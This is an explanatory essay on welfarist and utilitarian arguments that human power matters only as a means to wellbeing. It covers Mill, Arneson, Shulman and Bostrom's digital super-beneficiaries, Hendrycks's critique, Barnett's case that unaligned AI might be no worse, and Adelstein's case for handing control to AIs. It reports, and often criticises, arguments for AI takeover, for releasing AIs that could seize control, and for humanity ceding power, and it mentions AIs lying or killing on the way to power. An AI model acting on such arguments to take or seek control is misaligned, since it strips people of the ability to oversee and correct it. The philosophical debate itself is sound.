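# Welfarist and utilitarian views that human power matters only as a means to wellbeing

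## What it means to value human power only as a means

Welfarism is the view that how good an outcome is depends only on how well off the beings in it are. Welfarists can care a great deal about who holds power, since bad rulers make lives worse, but most care about it only because of its effect on wellbeing. Utilitarians, the best-known welfarists, have long argued this way about kings and parliaments. Some now apply the same reasoning to humanity as a whole, arguing that if AI systems came to run the world well, the end of human rule would be no loss in itself.

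To test the idea, suppose that some generations from now, AI systems make every important decision. They write the laws, direct the economy and decide whether civilization spreads beyond Earth. Every human lives very well, with good health, close friends, absorbing work for those who want it, and a free choice of where to live and whom to marry. The AIs don't threaten or deceive anyone. But no human vote, petition or strike changes anything major, and none ever will. What, if anything, have these people lost?

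Researchers who study AI risk take seriously the possibility that humans could stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any real influence over where civilization goes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how civilization could fail, defines this scenario as one in which humans have lost both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Depending on AI or temporarily delegating to it does not qualify. Parliaments might keep meeting and retain their formal authority, but have no effect. The analysis treats this loss as a possible curtailment of humanity's potential, and so as the same broad kind of disaster as extinction. A welfarist would ask why a future in which everyone is doing well belongs in that category.

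### Three kinds of power

Part of the difficulty is that "power" can mean several things. One is a person's control over their own life, which *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) defines as the capacity to determine its course from one's own motives and without external control. Another is a citizen's share in government, which includes a vote, a chance to hold office, and a hearing. A third is humanity's collective control of the future, which lasts as long as humans make the decisions that shape civilization, whatever arrangement they use to make them. People in the test case keep control of their own lives, but they have no share in government, except perhaps over parks and bus routes, and humanity has lost all collective control of the future.

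The word "disempowerment" also has several meanings. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with AI assistants, applies it to individual users, for instance when an assistant's value judgments replace a person's own. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales applies it to humanity as a whole. He distinguishes domination, in which someone holds illegitimate power over others, from incapacitation, in which people lose the ability to build a flourishing daily life, and from disenfranchisement, in which humans lack influence over the shape of civilization. In the test case, human disempowerment means lasting disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses the ability to decide how its future goes.

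Under Bales's definition, a human tyrant who ruled the planet would not disenfranchise humanity, because a human would still be making the decisions. Yet the tyrant's subjects would have no more say than the people in the test case. The usual reasons for valuing democracy therefore do not automatically apply to human control of the future. Anyone who mourns the loss of that control has to explain what a powerless person gains from having a human ruler.

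It is less clear whether the AIs in the test case dominate anyone. Power over others can be legitimate, and Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who directs a team with its consent and for its good. But power that someone could use against people's interests is plausibly illegitimate even if they never use it that way, so kindly AIs might still count as dominating humans. Bales mostly leaves open how bad this would be, remarking only that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from the loss of democratic control. He also assumes that the AIs have no concern for human flourishing, and the test case is hard because it drops that assumption.

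### What the theories of wellbeing imply

Something has intrinsic value if it is good in itself and instrumental value if it is good as a means to something else. Wealth is the stock example of an instrumental good in Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025); wellbeing is what ultimately makes a life go well for the person living it. Total utilitarianism takes welfarism and adds an instruction, that we ought to bring about the largest sum of wellbeing, whoever has it. If w₁, w₂, …, wₙ stand for the wellbeing of every being in an outcome, a total utilitarian ranks outcomes by

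w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ.

The sum also includes the wellbeing of animals and any digital minds (minds that run on computers) that can fare well or badly. Other welfarists combine individuals' levels of wellbeing differently, for example by giving extra weight to the worst off, but all welfarists agree that only these levels determine how good a world is. If every being fares exactly as well in the test case as in a twin world where humans govern themselves, a welfarist must call the two worlds equally good. The dispute is then about whether every being *could* fare equally well in both, which depends on what wellbeing is. Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* does.

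**Hedonism** is the view that a being's wellbeing consists only in its pleasant and unpleasant experiences. Jeremy Bentham, an early utilitarian, measured these by their duration and intensity. On this view, losing control of the future is bad only so far as it makes someone's experiences worse, for example by causing humiliation, boredom or a sense that nothing they do matters. Such feelings might be common under AI rule, but if nobody's experiences were worse, a hedonist would have to say that nobody had lost anything. John Stuart Mill, Bentham's successor, held that some pleasures are better in kind than others, so on his version the satisfactions of public life might count for more than those of leisure. Even then, people would have lost only a pleasure, and some other demanding activity might supply one just as good. Many people find hedonism too narrow, and their standard objection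 is Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imagined device that supplies any experience its user likes.

On the **preference view**, a being's wellbeing consists in getting what it wants, and a preference utilitarian maximizes wellbeing in this sense. If people want humans to govern themselves, the AI-run world frustrates that desire, even if they are cheerful and wrongly believe that their parliament still decides things. But some preference theorists count only desires about a person's own life, which may exclude a wish about who will govern the galaxy in a thousand years.

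People's preferences also adapt to their circumstances. Children who grow up under AI rule might never think of wanting anything else, and the simple preference view implies that they lose nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a similar case, an orphan brought up in a monastery who chooses to stay because he has no conception of life outside. One possible repair is to ask what people would want if they had full information. But on a preference view, people benefit only from the satisfaction of desires they actually have, so someone who *would* want self-government if they understood it gains nothing from receiving it now. A worse problem for using the preference view to protect human control is that rulers who shape desires can increase preference satisfaction by encouraging wishes that they find easy to grant.

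An **objective-list view** says that some things, such as knowledge, achievement or autonomy, make a life better whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. Welfarists are most likely to find a loss of wellbeing in the test case if they hold this view, but including autonomy on the list isn't enough. In this literature, autonomy usually means living one's own life in an informed and reflective way, which people in the test case do. The list would need to include something like taking part in governing, or achievements on a scale that only a self-governing species can manage. In *Reconceiving ‘Wellbeing’ in AI Governance*, Scaltsas (2023) considers a harsher case, in which AI gives everyone health care, education, work and housing but also decides what is good for each of them. In the Aristotelian tradition, a person's own choice is part of wellbeing, so Scaltsas concludes that such a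 system can't promise wellbeing at all. His argument counts against AIs that run people's private lives, but much less clearly against AIs that run only the state.

Critics also call list theories elitist, because they imply that things can be good for people who neither like nor want them. Some philosophers reply with a hybrid theory, on which the items on the list benefit only people who care about them. On this view, humans who don't care about politics lose nothing when AIs take it over.

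Welfarism alone does not imply that human power matters only as a means. A welfarist who thinks self-government is itself part of wellbeing gives it intrinsic value. To hold that power is only a means, a welfarist must also accept hedonism, a preference theory on which control matters only because people want it, or an objective-list theory that omits control.

### Three claims that come apart

People may be relaxed about AI rule for different reasons. Some think human power has no intrinsic value. Others think it has some, but that other goods outweigh it. Still others are predicting that AIs would use power better than humans do, rather than making a value judgment.

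The two value claims are inconsistent with each other, and neither depends on the prediction that AIs would use power better. A hedonist who expects AIs to govern disastrously gives human power no intrinsic value but still wants humans firmly in charge. Someone could also think human power is outweighed without expecting AIs to use it better. If AIs would govern about as well as humans but had interests of their own, and humans could keep control only by permanently subjugating them, a person might regret the end of human rule and still judge that the AIs' claim to a say weighs more.

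Someone can also accept the prediction that AIs would decide better and still reject both value claims. Many parents believe they could run a grown child's life better than the child does, but don't try to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* describes a political version of this idea, in which a right of self-government includes, within limits, a right to govern badly. Someone could apply the same idea to humanity as a whole.

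*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on how humanity might slowly lose influence to AI, is a good example of the prediction. It presents the argument that humans are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that a truly aligned AI (one with the goals we would want it to have) could do better on every count, so refusing to hand over control might be a grave mistake. It adds that handing over could increase "our effective control of the situation". That would be an odd selling point for someone who valued control only for its effects, though not necessarily an inconsistent one, since control is also useful.

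The case for a handoff, meaning deliberately letting AIs make most high-stakes decisions in place of humans, therefore needs more than one premise. If power is only a means, it matters a great deal whether the AIs would use it well. Even if they would, someone still has to show that the improvement is worth what humans give up. In the test case, the AIs govern well by assumption, so only the question of value remains.

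### Mill and the good despot

Utilitarians had a version of this argument long before computers. It was a common saying in Britain that despotic monarchy would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. Mill, in chapter III of *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), called this "a radical and most pernicious misconception". He first pointed out that a despot who governed well would have to be all-seeing and correctly informed about every branch of administration in every district, with only twenty-four hours a day for the job. He then supposed that such a despot existed, and still rejected the saying.

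One of Mill's reasons is that people are the best guardians of their own interests. Even well-meaning rulers overlook those who have no voice, or see their interests "with very different eyes". He thought that the Parliament of his day wished English workers well and, if anything, erred towards generosity, but that hardly any member ever looked at a question such as strikes as a working man would. Later evidence supports him. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that after African Americans regained the vote in the United States in 1965, they secured many more benefits from the state than before. This is a reason to distrust actual rulers, but it would not apply to a ruler who saw every interest clearly, as the AIs in the test case do by stipulation.

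Mill's other reason, that people develop by taking part in public affairs and are stunted when everything is done for them, holds up better under the stipulation. He imagined a ruler of "superhuman mental activity managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people" and asked what sort of human beings such a regime would form. He argued that few people think hard about matters they can't affect, and that those with nothing to do for their country stop caring about it. Jury service and parish office, by contrast, make private citizens weigh interests other than their own. Mill thought that in a civilized country a good despotism is worse for people than a bad one because it makes them more passive. He claimed that the mild rule of Augustus left the Romans without the spirit to rebel against Tiberius.

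Both reasons concern effects on people's lives. This is plain for the point about guarding interests. The point about development comes closer to valuing power for itself, since Mill calls the active, self-helping character "intrinsically the best", but the intrinsic value belongs to the character, and a share in power is the training that produces it. If something else trained people as well, the argument would give no reason to prefer self-government. Mill's stated test is that the best form of government is the one with the greatest amount of beneficial consequences, immediate and prospective, although he also complains that a despot's subjects have no voice in their own destiny and that even under a lenient despot they would be "legally slaves", which sounds like an objection to the arrangement itself. He applied the test consistently. He accepted temporary dictatorship in an extreme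 emergency, and he proposed extra votes for the educated, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that anyone has a birthright to an equal share of power.

So before evaluating the test case, Mill would probably have questioned its premise that people with nothing important to decide could go on living very well for generations. His doubt rests on a causal claim for which he offers thin support, mostly sweeping contrasts, such as Greek cities against Persian provinces, mixed with the national stereotypes of his time. Some modern critics of democracy argue that political participation makes people worse. The people in the test case also still have work, families and projects to exercise their faculties, though no one knows whether those would be enough.

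Richard Arneson, a contemporary American philosopher, defends the same approach without Mill's theory of character. In *Democracy is not intrinsically just*, Arneson (2004) applies to political power a line from a Bertolt Brecht play, that things belong to people who are good for them. He argues that a person has a moral right to a share of power exactly to the extent that granting it produces the best consequences overall. Being born into a modern society therefore doesn't give anyone a right to an equal vote, just as noble birth doesn't give anyone a right to rule. Arneson still supports democracy. He holds that power over other people can be justified only by the protection of their interests or rights. Because he includes rights, his view shows that a person can judge governments by their results without being a utilitarian.

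Opponents answer that democracy is fair in itself. Some say it gives everyone an equal part in shaping the world they all have to live in, and others say unequal power gives people unequal standing. Arneson was writing about humans governing humans, where he thinks the results favour democracy anyway, but his principle doesn't mention species. Under it, if AIs governed with better results than humans could, being born human would give nobody a right to rule in their place. Those results would have to include the AIs' own wellbeing, if they can have any.

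## Digital minds and their claim on resources

If digital minds can fare well or badly, a total utilitarian has to count their wellbeing, which might add up to far more than humanity's. In 1974, Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters" that gain much more from any sacrifice than others lose by making it. He thought they embarrassed utilitarians, whose theory seems to require sacrificing everyone to them. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that people could one day build such beings.

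Shulman and Bostrom find the "monster" in "utility monster" insulting to someone who may simply have great needs or an extraordinarily good life, so they coin "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more wellbeing from a given resource than a human can. They also discuss "super-patients", whose interests would count for more than equally strong human interests. Philosophers disagree about whether anything could have more moral status than a human, and Shulman and Bostrom mostly avoid relying on the claim that something could. They need only the weaker assumption that a digital mind's interests could matter for their own sake as much as a human's do.

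### Nine routes to a super-beneficiary

Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways digital minds might outdo humans. Four of them (cost of living, copying, speed and size) matter on almost any theory of wellbeing.

A digital mind needs no house or car, doesn't fall ill or age, and runs on hardware that has become steadily cheaper. Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which adds up to 120 months of digital life. When energy is scarce, a utilitarian could then favour the human only if a month of human life contained more than 120 times as much wellbeing as a month of digital life.

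People already reason this way about taxes. The economist Noah Smith (2026), in *The problem(s) with utilitarianism*, gives the example of taking $1 billion from Elon Musk and dividing it among 10,000 working-class people, because Musk would hardly notice and each of them would gain a lot. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, the whole human race is in Musk's position, but it would not survive the transfer.

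The ratio is hypothetical, and *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critique from Arb Research, criticizes the paper for offering little evidence that digital minds would need fewer resources than humans. How much power the example allows each digital mind depends on what counts as sustaining a human. A human body runs on roughly 100 watts, so if only food counts, each digital mind gets less than one watt. If heating, transport and all other energy use in a rich country count too, each gets a few dozen watts.

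Copying takes moments, so a digital population could grow until it ran out of hardware. The critique's objection is that a larger population does not necessarily use resources more efficiently. A billion digital minds may have more total wellbeing than a million humans without any of them getting more out of a given resource. That is right, but copying still matters because each extra dollar benefits one person less and less, while a population that can always add another member can go on benefiting at the same rate.

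Digital minds could also think thousands of times faster than humans, and so fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. Running a mind faster takes more hardware, at first about twice as much for twice the speed, so it may take at least as much hardware per year of experience as making copies. But the benefit goes to a mind that already exists, which matters on some ethical views.

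If larger minds gain wellbeing more slowly than they use up resources, vast numbers of tiny minds would produce the most wellbeing from a given supply. If wellbeing grows faster than resource use, a few giant minds would produce the most. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient.

Two more routes to greater wellbeing matter mainly to hedonists. Hunger limits the pleasure of eating, and boredom dulls repeated delights, because natural selection shaped human feelings to promote reproduction rather than happiness. Designers could relax these limits so that a digital mind enjoyed itself far more of the time. Shulman and Bostrom call this hedonic skew. More speculatively, designers could widen the hedonic range and create pleasures that no human brain can produce. Evolution may have made the worst pains more intense than the best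 pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing and no single meal improves them nearly as much. A digital mind need not have this imbalance.

The Arb Research critique expresses doubt that one mind's peak pleasures can be more intense than another's. A commenter replied that someone could copy a human brain and alter it step by step, making its experiences more intense each time. This might show that one mind's pleasure is greater, but a utilitarian who adds up wellbeing also needs to know how much greater.

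For preference utilitarians, the simplest method would be to build minds with wishes that are very easy to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom's examples are wishes that at least fourteen stars exist and that someone press a certain red button at least once. Such minds might not even need to be conscious, if having a preference just means behaving in a goal-directed way. Some preference theorists disregard silly desires, such as an obsession with counting the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. But digital minds could also want love, knowledge and achievement, and satisfy those wants in virtual reality using few resources.

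Making preferences superhumanly *strong* is harder to understand. In standard decision theory, if a utility function u(x) represents an agent's choices, then a·u(x) + b represents the same choices for any positive number a. An agent's choices alone therefore can't show that it wants things a million times more than anyone else does. To add preferences, a utilitarian must put them on a common scale. Scoring every agent's worst outcome as 0 and best as 1 would largely rule out super-beneficiaries of this kind, but it might give a digital thermostat as much weight as a person. Weighting agents by their bargaining power would avoid this, but Shulman and Bostrom think it comes perilously close to "might makes right". They don't solve the problem, so this is probably the weakest of the nine routes.

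The remaining route relies on objective-list theories of wellbeing. A digital mind might know more than any human, have more and deeper friendships, and pursue elaborate projects without tiring. The Arb Research critique points out that a good life may need a balance of such goods, which a mind built to excel at one of them could lack. Adding self-government to the list may still not protect human power, because digital minds could presumably govern themselves too, and there could be many more of them.

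### Before and after the minds exist

Whether to create super-beneficiaries is a different question from how to treat them once they exist. People who think it good to create happy lives will find the prospect very attractive. Those who give priority to existing people can resist it by adopting Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On a strict version of this view, nobody has a duty to create super-beneficiaries, and there is a duty not to create them if doing so would harm people alive today.

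Shulman and Bostrom reply that most people would reject the strict version, which claims that an act is good only if it makes some particular person better off, because it would also leave no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change. Arb Research answers that someone can deny that creating happy people is good without accepting the strict version. The climate example therefore doesn't rule out every objection to creating these minds. Some opponents also hold that we have no duty to create happy lives but a strong duty to avoid creating miserable ones, even if that requires large sacrifices from humans.

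Once digital minds are running, they are existing individuals with interests of their own, so priority for existing people covers them as well. Shulman and Bostrom write that from a "simple utilitarian perspective", assuming that everyone complies, humans ought to transfer all resources to the super-beneficiaries and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful".

Shulman and Bostrom do not adopt this conclusion. They note that it conflicts with many ethical theories, for instance those on which giving away one's own possessions is generous but optional and giving away other people's is forbidden. But they also argue that ordinary egalitarian principles lead partway toward it. Suppose a government pays a basic income to everyone who has lost work to AI, and digital minds qualify. If digital minds multiply fast enough, an equal payment would fall below what a human needs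 to survive. If officials instead spent the money to buy the most life, they would fund a year for a digital mind rather than a day for a human.

Basic income need not be equal, however. The Arb Research critique compares humans to disabled people, who receive extra benefits in many countries without this being considered unfair to others. This answers the objection about discrimination, but the money could still run out if the digital population kept growing. Shulman and Bostrom therefore consider limits on reproduction. They argue that if humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would regulate that too.

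### Dividing the resources

Shulman and Bostrom next compare three policies:

- **A:** humans get 100% of resources.
- **B:** super-beneficiaries get 100%.
- **C:** super-beneficiaries get 99.99%, and humans get 0.01%.

If value is linear in resources, as it would be if each extra unit supported more digital minds, then C is about 99.99% as good as B for a total utilitarian. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that from an ordinary human perspective C may also be "90+%" as desirable as A, because digital minds would make the world astronomically rich. As Arb Research points out in its critique, they don't explain the number, but presumably they assume that extra wealth helps people less and less.

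A rough calculation, which is not in their paper, shows how much depends on the details. Suppose total wealth grows to 10ᵏ times today's level, and every tenfold increase in human wealth brings the same additional benefit. Under A, humans have 10ᵏ times today's wealth and a benefit of k. Under C, they have a ten-thousandth of that, and a benefit of k − 4. As a share of what A gives them, C therefore gives humans

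(k − 4)/k = 1 − 4/k.

This is 60% when k is 10 and reaches 90% only when k is 40. Capturing the Sun's entire output would multiply humanity's present energy use by about 10¹³, which gives roughly 70%. Multiplying it by 10⁴⁰ would take more suns than astronomers think the observable universe contains. So if benefits are logarithmic, "90+%" looks too high unless wealth grows much faster than energy use. If benefits level off quickly, because money can do only so much for a person, C gives humans nearly as much benefit as A. Even at 60%, humanity would be a million times richer than it is today.

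On any of these assumptions, C looks attractive to people who don't know whether A or B would otherwise prevail. Shulman and Bostrom recommend it partly as a hedge against moral error and partly for practical political reasons. It would be hard to sustain, because humans with 0.01% of the resources, outnumbered by faster minds, could hardly enforce it themselves. Shulman and Bostrom therefore suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to uphold it.

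Shulman and Bostrom recognize that designing minds to consent may be wrong, as many people would think it wrong to engineer children to be loyal. But programmers have to give a mind some preferences, and Shulman and Bostrom think it reasonable to choose ones with good consequences. The humans in such a world would be rich and would depend on other minds' continuing goodwill, like those who live well under AI rule in the earlier test case.

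### A tentative constitution

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) extends the compromise from resources to laws and institutions. Bostrom and Shulman offer their propositions "very tentatively" and say they are not yet ready to endorse them with confidence.

Both papers propose two principles for preventing unfair discrimination. Under the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, two beings that function alike and have identical conscious experiences have equal moral status, even if one runs on neurons and the other on silicon. The Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination extends this to beings that differ only in how they came into existence. Neither principle implies that any machine is conscious. The Arb Research critique notes that someone who thinks consciousness requires biological neurons could accept the substrate principle and still deny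 that digital minds have interests at all.

Equal status doesn't require equal treatment either. For example, Bostrom and Shulman note that a life-saving treatment might go to a younger patient, who would benefit more from it. They also mention theories on which relationships can raise a being's status, as they may for pets and babies. Such theories would allow exceptions to the substrate principle.

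Elections pose a more immediate difficulty, because if anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, the side that can afford the most copies wins. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that societies would have to either modify the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. In their earlier paper, they raise the possibility that people who duplicate themselves would have to share their voting power with the copies.

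Bostrom and Shulman also suggest three minimum shares for humans, and think the case for each is weaker than the case for the one before. The first is that everyone should have at least a fantastically good life. The second is that each person should have at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe. For eight billion people, that adds up to 0.0008%, less than a tenth of humanity's share under policy C. The third is that humanity as a whole should control a significant fraction, for example 10%, which is a thousand times its share under C. At the same time, they want superintelligent digital minds to exist, to thrive and to "play a major role in shaping the future".

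This is a pluralist compromise for people who disagree about what matters, and it includes no argument that human power lacks intrinsic value. Someone who valued human control for its own sake could support the 10% share, since it would give humans control over resources as well as the use of them. The two papers do show that digital minds might have interests strong enough to compete with human control. That could support the view that human power has value but is outweighed, though Bostrom and Shulman don't draw that conclusion.

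### Would a utilitarian accept replacing humanity?

Some critics suspect that moderate proposals of this kind don't follow from the principles behind them. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) argue that Jonathan Birch, Jeff Sebo and Webb Keane, in recent books on animals and AI, endorse principles that invite a radical demotion of human interests but then recommend fairly conservative policies. Shulman and Bostrom at least state the radical implication openly. But because they base their compromise on moral uncertainty and practical politics, it gives little reassurance about what a fully convinced utilitarian would do.

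The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks makes this his main complaint in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), published by AI Frontiers. He argues that if AIs could feel more pleasure per watt than humans and vastly outnumber them, impartial utilitarians would have to accept replacing humanity. He likens humanity's 0.01% share to life in a terrarium, and doubts that utilitarians would protect even that if they had to choose. In his example, the public votes to keep humans in charge. Utilitarians who think this would sacrifice too much future AI wellbeing are tempted to release AIs that could take control, despite the risk of human extinction.

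The ratio of 120 to 1 illustrates how strong the temptation could be. Suppose, for illustration, that resources always produce 120 times as much wellbeing in digital minds as in humans, and that a utilitarian must choose between policy A for certain and a gamble that leads to policy B if it succeeds and to nothing of value if it fails. The gamble has the higher expected total wellbeing whenever its chance of success is above 1 in 120, or about 0.8%. Policy C would be much better than the gamble, but Hendrycks is worried about cases where nobody can guarantee C.

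Several replies appear in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a discussion on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. One commenter says a utilitarian can want humans to survive and stay in control because AIs might have no wellbeing, suffer, or fail to create a flourishing future. Another argues that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue arbitrary goals instead of anyone's wellbeing, although a third responds that it could still be good at promoting its own wellbeing. The first two replies give strong reasons against gambling on AIs now, since the chance of success might be tiny and failure might be much worse than nothing. But they make the case for human survival depend on facts about AIs that could change, so they don't answer Hendrycks's objection to the principle.

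One commenter defends impartiality itself, arguing that Hendrycks assumes it must be wrong because he and others dislike where it leads, but that slave owners would have disliked where it led too. The comparison is a fair warning against trusting people's judgment when they stand to lose. It is less convincing as a defence of replacement, because abolition required slave owners to give up their power over other people, but not to die out.

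Hendrycks's own alternative, which he calls Eigenism, weights a person's care for others by how closely connected they are. Where a total utilitarian adds up everyone's wellbeing equally, an Eigenist in effect multiplies each individual's wellbeing, w, by a weight for connection, c:

c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + cₙwₙ.

Parents can then put their own children first, and humans can show AIs some consideration without letting AIs replace them. But the weights can produce odd results. A commenter in the forum discussion reports that the paper on Eigenism gives a family dog about 75% as much weight as all strangers from different cultures combined. The commenter also worries that Eigenism would justify favouring one's own gender or race, but acknowledges that Hendrycks denies that it supports racism.

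Shulman and Bostrom had already pointed out a different problem with favouring one's own community, which is that digital minds might belong to it as advisers, administrators or personal assistants. People might have closer ties to them than to distant human strangers, and a rule based on connection would then protect some AIs ahead of some humans.

Smith gives another reason to distrust the utilitarian conclusion. Utilitarians have long struggled to say who should get the happiness and how to compare populations of different sizes. Smith observes that in practice people use utilitarianism only where these problems don't come up, and he expects AI to make the problems much harder to ignore. Digital minds would raise both, because their designers could choose how many there are and how much each can enjoy. If Smith is right, utilitarianism's success in justifying policies such as redistribution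 among humans is only weak evidence that it is right about digital minds.

Émile Torres (2026), in *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*, is more concerned with how people might use the argument. Torres warns that utilitarians at AI companies could persuade policymakers to grant AI models moral standing, providing an "ethical" pretext for putting human needs second. Humans could then lose out gradually, without anyone openly choosing policy B. This is a reason to demand good evidence that AIs have wellbeing before giving them a claim on resources that humans need to live, though it has no bearing on whether any particular AI can suffer. If some can, refusing them moral standing would also do harm.

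## Whether humans or AIs should decide, judged by results

If power is only a means to wellbeing, it should go to whoever would use it best. Utilitarians who accept this still have to predict how humans and AIs would use it, and their predictions differ sharply. Some think even AIs with goals nobody intended might do about as well as humans.

### Would unaligned AIs do worse?

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Matthew Barnett argues that for a total utilitarian, the value of alignment research, which tries to make AIs share human preferences, is very uncertain and "plausibly approximately neutral". Alignment changes what AIs want, but a utilitarian cares whether beings feel good or get what they want, and AIs with odd goals might do so as much as AIs with human goals. He considers an AI's desire to make paperclips no less worthy than a person's desire for a luxury watch.

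He thinks the argument could fail if unaligned AIs were less likely to be conscious, or less likely to want to create more conscious beings. He replies to the first worry that consciousness arguably evolved separately in octopuses and humans, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm, and that most theories tie it to kinds of information processing that AIs could share. He replies to the second that few humans are total utilitarians either. Most people want comfort for themselves and their families, and many would rather leave wild land alone than cover it with data centres full of happy minds.

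The octopus shows that evolution can produce consciousness more than once, but it is weaker evidence that training can produce it in machines. A commenter on Barnett's post suggested that pain and pleasure may have evolved because an animal has to learn and act with the same brain. AI developers can separate learning from acting, so their systems might never need to feel anything.

Barnett thinks alignment is clearly good for people alive today, because AIs that shared human preferences would try to keep them alive and make them richer. He is much less sure that slowing AI down would help them. He cites a model by the economist Chad Jones in which people whose benefit from wealth grows logarithmically would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for AI's economic gains. People whose benefit levels off would accept far less risk, unless AI also lengthened their lives.

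In a later discussion, Barnett offered his own rough calculation for a ten-year pause that cuts the chance of AI killing everyone from 2% to 1%. About 68 million people would die each year, so if AI could have saved them all, the pause would result in 680 million deaths, or 8.3% of humanity, to remove a 1% risk of extinction. That assumption is extravagant, but on these numbers the pause does more harm than good even if AI would have prevented only an eighth of the deaths. The result changes if a pause removes much more risk, as his debate opponent expected, or if future generations count.

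### The asteroid and the takeover

Many people who want to delay AI do count future generations, and they borrow Bostrom's argument that even a small reduction in the risk of catastrophe is worth a long wait, because a catastrophe could destroy nearly all the future's value while a delay only postpones that value. In a later post, Barnett argues that this reasoning applies to asteroids but not to AI. A large enough asteroid would kill everyone and leave no civilization behind, whereas AIs that killed or disempowered humanity could go on to build a civilization across many galaxies, and its members might live well. He concludes that people who treat the two disasters alike are usually relying on an attachment to the human species, which utilitarianism doesn't support.

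Barnett says that human extinction would be terrible for the people alive when it happened. He also accepts that someone could make a utilitarian case for delay by showing that AIs would lack consciousness, or that misaligned AI would lead to immense suffering. He complains that advocates of delay seldom do so.

The contrast is real, and calling both events "extinction" obscures it. But it shows only that a takeover *might* be followed by a good future. The replies to Barnett's posts give several reasons to think that a future under human control would contain more of what a utilitarian values.

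One commenter, who works on AI safety, argued that nearly all the wellbeing in a large future would come from agents who set out to create it, because minds designed to flourish could get far more wellbeing out of a given amount of computing than minds designed to do office work. On this view, the choice between humans and AIs depends mostly on which would be more likely to make the attempt after long reflection. The commenter expected thoughtful humans to agree with one another more than with AIs. One participant guessed that human control would be perhaps four times as good as AI control, and that being personally in charge would be about three times better again, so the estimate for human control partly reflects how much people trust minds like their own.

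A takeover would also be evidence that the AIs responsible had bad values. Developers train AIs to be helpful and not to disempower humanity. If AIs did so anyway, some of that training would have failed, and they would probably have lied, stolen or killed along the way. This reply seems to me the most persuasive because it doesn't assume that AIs in general have bad values.

Another commenter offered a toy model. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, humans hold a thousand of them, and utilitarianism is one of the thousand. If a human future gives each equal weight, utilitarianism gets 1/1,000. Now suppose unaligned AIs hold S values drawn at random from the million. The chance that utilitarianism is among them is S/1,000,000, and if it is, its weight is 1/S, so its expected weight is

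(S/1,000,000) × (1/S) = 1/1,000,000.

By one estimate, human control would turn out a thousand times better than AI control. Barnett answered that AIs' values won't be random, because AIs learn from human writing, and that creating many good experiences is a simple idea that many kinds of mind might reach. A commenter thought humans came to utilitarianism partly through feeling pleasure, pain and empathy, which AIs may not share.

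### Does the uncertainty run both ways?

Barnett's general answer is that the uncertainty is symmetric. An AI civilization could turn out far better or far worse than a human one, so nobody should presume it would be worse. He is right that ignorance alone can't justify that presumption. But symmetric uncertainty doesn't justify indifference when one choice is permanent and people can learn more before making it.

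Suppose, for illustration, that human control is worth 1 and AI control is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2. Choosing either one now has an expected value of 1. If humans instead stay in charge, find out which kind of AI they have, and hand over only to the good kind, the expected value is

½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5.

When a commenter made a similar point, Barnett replied that waiting preserves options only if humans would use them well. This is a fair reply. If humans would act on what they learned with probability *p*, waiting is worth 1 + *p*/2, so there is no gain if they would never act on it. But the only loss would then be the delay itself, and a total utilitarian who looks billions of years ahead should consider a few years a small loss. Barnett's case against delay is therefore stronger when he argues from the interests of people alive now, who may die before it ends.

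Barnett thinks AIs could gain power without seizing it. In a separate forum comment, he says he is happy to bring even unaligned AIs into the legal system and grant them some control of the future, as he would for human children who don't share his values.

### The case for a deliberate handoff

Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, goes further in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), where he argues that humans should eventually choose to give AIs most high-stakes decisions. He wrote the essay while visiting Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

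Adelstein expects AIs to outdo humans in virtue, competence and speed. Evolution did not select for morality as such, while designers can aim directly for compassion and honour. Superintelligent AIs could also judge hard practical problems better, such as how to divide resources in space without wasting them on competition. If technology advances very quickly, some threats may require faster decisions than any human can make.

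Adelstein objects to keeping humans in charge with AIs as advisers, which he compares to giving an amateur a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. He also doubts that people would listen. Those who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely change their diet, and he expects humans to ignore unwelcome advice about wild animals or digital minds. Good advice would then correct only the errors people were willing to give up.

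He guesses that a world run on a compromise between reasonable moral theories has less than 10% of the value of a world run on the correct values, and that a world nobody steers by any particular values has less than 10% of the value of the compromise. He expects an unsteered world if humans don't hand off control to AIs, so on his estimates human control would lose more than 99% of the future's potential value. If he is right about the ratio, a 1 in 100 chance of achieving the correct values would be enough to give AI rule a higher expected value than human rule, even if failure were worth nothing.

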